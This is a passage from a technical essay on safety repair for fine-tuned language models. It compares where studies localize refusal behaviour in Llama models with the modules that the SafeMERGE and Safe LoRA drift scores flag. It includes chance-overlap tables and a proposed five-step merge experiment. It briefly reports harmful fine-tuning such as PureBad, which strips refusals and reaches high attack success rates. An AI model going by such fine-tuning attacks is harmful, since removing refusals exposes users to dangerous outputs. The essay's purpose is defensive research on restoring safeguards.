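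Researchers who edit facts in language models have already tested whether the best place to change a model is where an experiment locates the behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, completes correctly.

Causal tracing, the localization method, first adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the probability that the model places the Space Needle in Seattle falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations at one layer and its neighbours, and measures how much of the probability returns. If most of it returns, those activations hold information about the fact.

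They made the edits with ROME, which makes a small change to one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They edited each fact at nine layers in turn. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Editing success was almost unrelated to the tracing result. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

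Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from edits that failed at layer 28, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. This makes the study more relevant to SafeMERGE, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is not evidence that the layer is special. According to the tracing, GPT-J stores many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME and a related method can change them by editing layers 4–9.

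Hase and colleagues found that tracing predicted editing success better when they changed the editing task to resemble the tracing experiment, with a noised subject and the correct answer as the target. Even then, tracing explained only a small fraction of the variation in success, and always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model, using truthfulness as the behaviour. The researchers picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each one alone. Five were as effective as the edits they were compared with, but none of the five stood out on a classifier test, the usual way to find heads that represent truthfulness. Because several unrelated heads worked equally well, the researchers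 concluded that even a very narrow and nearly optimal edit is not evidence of localization.

If the same share of modules could each restore refusals on their own, a random set of eight would include at least one of them about 85% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues' finding that merging eight modules sharply reduces harmfulness would then be unsurprising. The true share is probably lower, because each intervention was optimised separately, while a merge blends in one fixed adapter at one fixed weight.

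Neither study concerns refusals. A single fact is a much narrower target than a general habit of refusing, and the choice of layer does seem to matter for refusals during fine-tuning, since freezing Llama-2's later layers gave no protection. The two studies show that a successful repair doesn't by itself establish where a behavior is located, but they don't show that inferring location from repair fails for safety.

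### Weights that the score cannot flag

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE adapt only the query and value matrices, which hold about 15% of the weights in Llama-2-7B. In the transplants by Zong and colleagues, most of the refusals came from the feed-forward weights. If transplants show which weights produce refusals, even an accurate drift score can't flag most of them, because these methods don't adapt the feed-forward weights.

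Repairs to query and value matrices still restore refusals, and the two findings are compatible. A transplant starts from a model with no safety-trained weights, so it has to bring in everything that refusing requires. A model fine-tuned with LoRA still has its aligned feed-forward weights, because LoRA froze them. Fine-tuning changed the signal that reaches them from the attention matrices, and repairing those matrices brings that signal closer to what it was. In the example above, module A would be a query matrix and module B a feed-forward matrix. This account also fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition.

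The setup almost guarantees that attention repairs succeed, because removing all 64 updates restores the aligned model exactly, regardless of which modules carry its safety. Experiments with these adapters can at most show that some query and value matrices matter more than others.

One Safe LoRA experiment did involve the other matrices. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples in PureBad, then projected the weight changes. The attack success rate fell from 95.45% to 3.03%, and the conversation score rose from 4.33 to 6.40. They say the settings follow the LoRA version of this test, in which they projected every module, so they presumably did the same here. The result therefore doesn't show which feed-forward matrices the score would pick.

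Applying the score to feed-forward matrices would raise a new problem, because a random update's baseline score depends on the shape of the matrix. For a random V with d rows and k columns, the baseline is about 1/√(1 + d/k). In Llama-2-7B, two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer have 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, which gives 0.52. The third has the opposite shape, which gives 0.85. The square query and value matrices give 0.71. At SafeMERGE's threshold of 0.70 for this model, the rule would flag the two tall feed-forward matrices in every layer after a random update and pass the wide one. Real alignment differences aren't random, but a threshold that works for attention matrices may well flag feed-forward matrices because of their shape.

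### Comparing the maps

Comparing the flagged modules with the localized ones requires knowing which modules the rule flagged. Djuhera and colleagues give the number of flagged modules for each model but don't name them, though they have released their code. Hsu and colleagues mark their seven projected modules in a plot but don't list them.

Only the *Safe Pruning LoRA* paper describes where the flagged modules are in the network, and its ten modules with the lowest cosine scores were mostly in the first and last layers. This fits poorly with the localization experiments, which mostly point to early and middle layers. Li and colleagues interpret attention patterns as showing three stages, in which the earliest layers focus on words such as "how" and "the", the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the later layers process meaning. If so, modules in the first and last layers would have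 little to do with recognising a harmful request. They could still be reasonable places for a repair, especially the late ones, which act on what the middle layers have recognised.

A list of the flagged modules would also need a chance baseline, because a rule that flags almost half of the modules will overlap with any range of layers. Layers 6–14 of Llama-2-7B hold 18 of the 64 query and value matrices. A random choice of 28 modules would include about 8 of these on average (28 × 18/64), and a random choice of seven would include about 2.

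The table extends this to other localized ranges. The last column gives the smallest overlap that a random choice would have less than a 5% chance of reaching.

| Localized range | Query and value matrices in the range | Flagged modules | Average overlap by chance | Overlap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layers 6–14 (scaling) | 18 | 28 (SafeMERGE) | 7.9 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B, layers 6–14 (scaling) | 18 | 7 (Safe LoRA) | 2.0 | 5 |
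| Llama-2-7B, layers 4–6 (deleting layers) | 6 | 28 (SafeMERGE) | 2.6 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, layers 4–6 (deleting layers) | 6 | 7 (Safe LoRA) | 0.7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8–11 (transplant) | 8 | 29 (SafeMERGE) | 3.6 | 7 |

Ten of SafeMERGE's 28 modules could fall in layers 6–14 without meaning much, even though that is more than half of the 18 modules in those layers. For layers 4–6, the rule would have to flag all six matrices for the overlap to be meaningful. Safe LoRA's seven modules would all miss layers 6–14 about 9% of the time by chance, so zero overlap would also be weak evidence.

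These figures are calculated as if every module were equally likely to be flagged, independently of its neighbours. Neighbouring layers probably have similar alignment differences and therefore similar scores, which would make large overlaps more common by chance than the table shows. A fairer test would be to slide a window of nine layers along the network, count the flagged modules at each of the 24 possible positions, and check whether the count for layers 6–14 is unusually high. In models such as Llama-3.1, where query and value matrices have different shapes, the two types should also be compared separately.

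Methods for locating safety layers may not agree well enough to serve as a standard. On Llama-2-7B, the ranges found by deleting layers and by scaling them share only layer 6. One range is three layers long and the other is 6–14. A three-layer range placed at random would share 0.9 of a layer with 6–14 on average, so the two ranges agree about as well as chance would predict. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in definition, method and purpose. If they are right, a drift score could match one range but not the other, and both results would be correct.

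The transplant and scaling results seem to agree better in the Llama-3 family. Transplants in the Llama-3.1 pair pointed to layers 8–11, which are within the 6–12 range that scaling identified for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This is the only one of the eight four-layer groups tested that falls entirely inside that range, so a group picked at random would have had a one-in-eight chance of matching. But the transplant result for this pair rests on very few refusals, and the two experiments used different releases of the model.

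The drift score is meant to find damage, so the map from freezing layers during fine-tuning is the most suitable comparison. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, that map happens to be the same as the one from scaling.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The papers on Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE contain no localization experiments, and the localization studies contain no drift scores. A decisive test would produce both maps for one model and then merge safe weights according to each. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a good choice because other researchers have already localized its refusals in more than one way. The experiment would have five steps:

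1. Train a task adapter and a safety adapter on all seven matrices in each of the 32 layers, which makes 224 modules. PubMedQA is a suitable task, because Llama-2 gains far more from it than from GSM8K. Repeat the training with several random seeds, since the harm varies between runs.
2. Compute the drift score of every task update, along with the average score of random updates in the same module. Choose the flagged modules by how far each score falls below its own baseline, so that shape doesn't decide the result.
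3. Map the damage. Delete the task updates from one group of modules at a time, for example the attention or the feed-forward matrices of four neighbouring layers, and record how far the harmfulness rate falls.
4. Map the safety of the original aligned model by scaling or deleting the same groups and recording how its refusals change.
5. Merge the safety adapter into the flagged modules, into the same number of modules from each map, and into 20 random sets of that number. Every set should have the same mix of module types, because feed-forward matrices are larger and a merge there changes more weights.

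The last step should also test deleting the task updates from the chosen modules without adding a safety adapter. Deletion can only undo what fine-tuning did, whereas an adapter can create refusals even in modules that fine-tuning never harmed. If the flagged modules did better than random ones with the adapter but not with deletion, the score would be identifying good places to add safety rather than places that had lost it.

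Each version needs 23 merges: one for the flagged modules, two for the maps and 20 for the random sets. With HexPhi's 330 requests, that makes 7,590 answers per version for a judge model to label. The test also needs to measure accuracy on PubMedQA and refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the 721 that Li and colleagues used. If the flagged set were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of beating all 20 random sets.

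Small differences would still be hard to detect. At a harmfulness rate of 8%, the sampling error on 330 requests is about 1.5 points, so two merges would have to differ by around four points before the difference was clearly more than noise. Running several answers per request and adding DirectHarm would reduce the sampling error.

The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion for this model |
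|---|---|
| Flagged modules beat random ones and overlap both maps more than chance | The score finds modules that refusals depend on and that fine-tuning damaged |
| Flagged modules beat random ones and overlap only the damage map | The score finds damage, which is enough for a repair, but not where safety sits |
| Flagged modules beat random ones and overlap neither map | The score finds good places to merge for some other reason |
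| Flagged modules do no better than random ones | The selection adds nothing, and a developer could merge any modules |

An easier version could use SafeMERGE's existing adapters and compare the 28 flagged modules of Llama-2 with random sets of 28 from the same 64. This would test whether the choice of modules matters, but it would not test the feed-forward weights.
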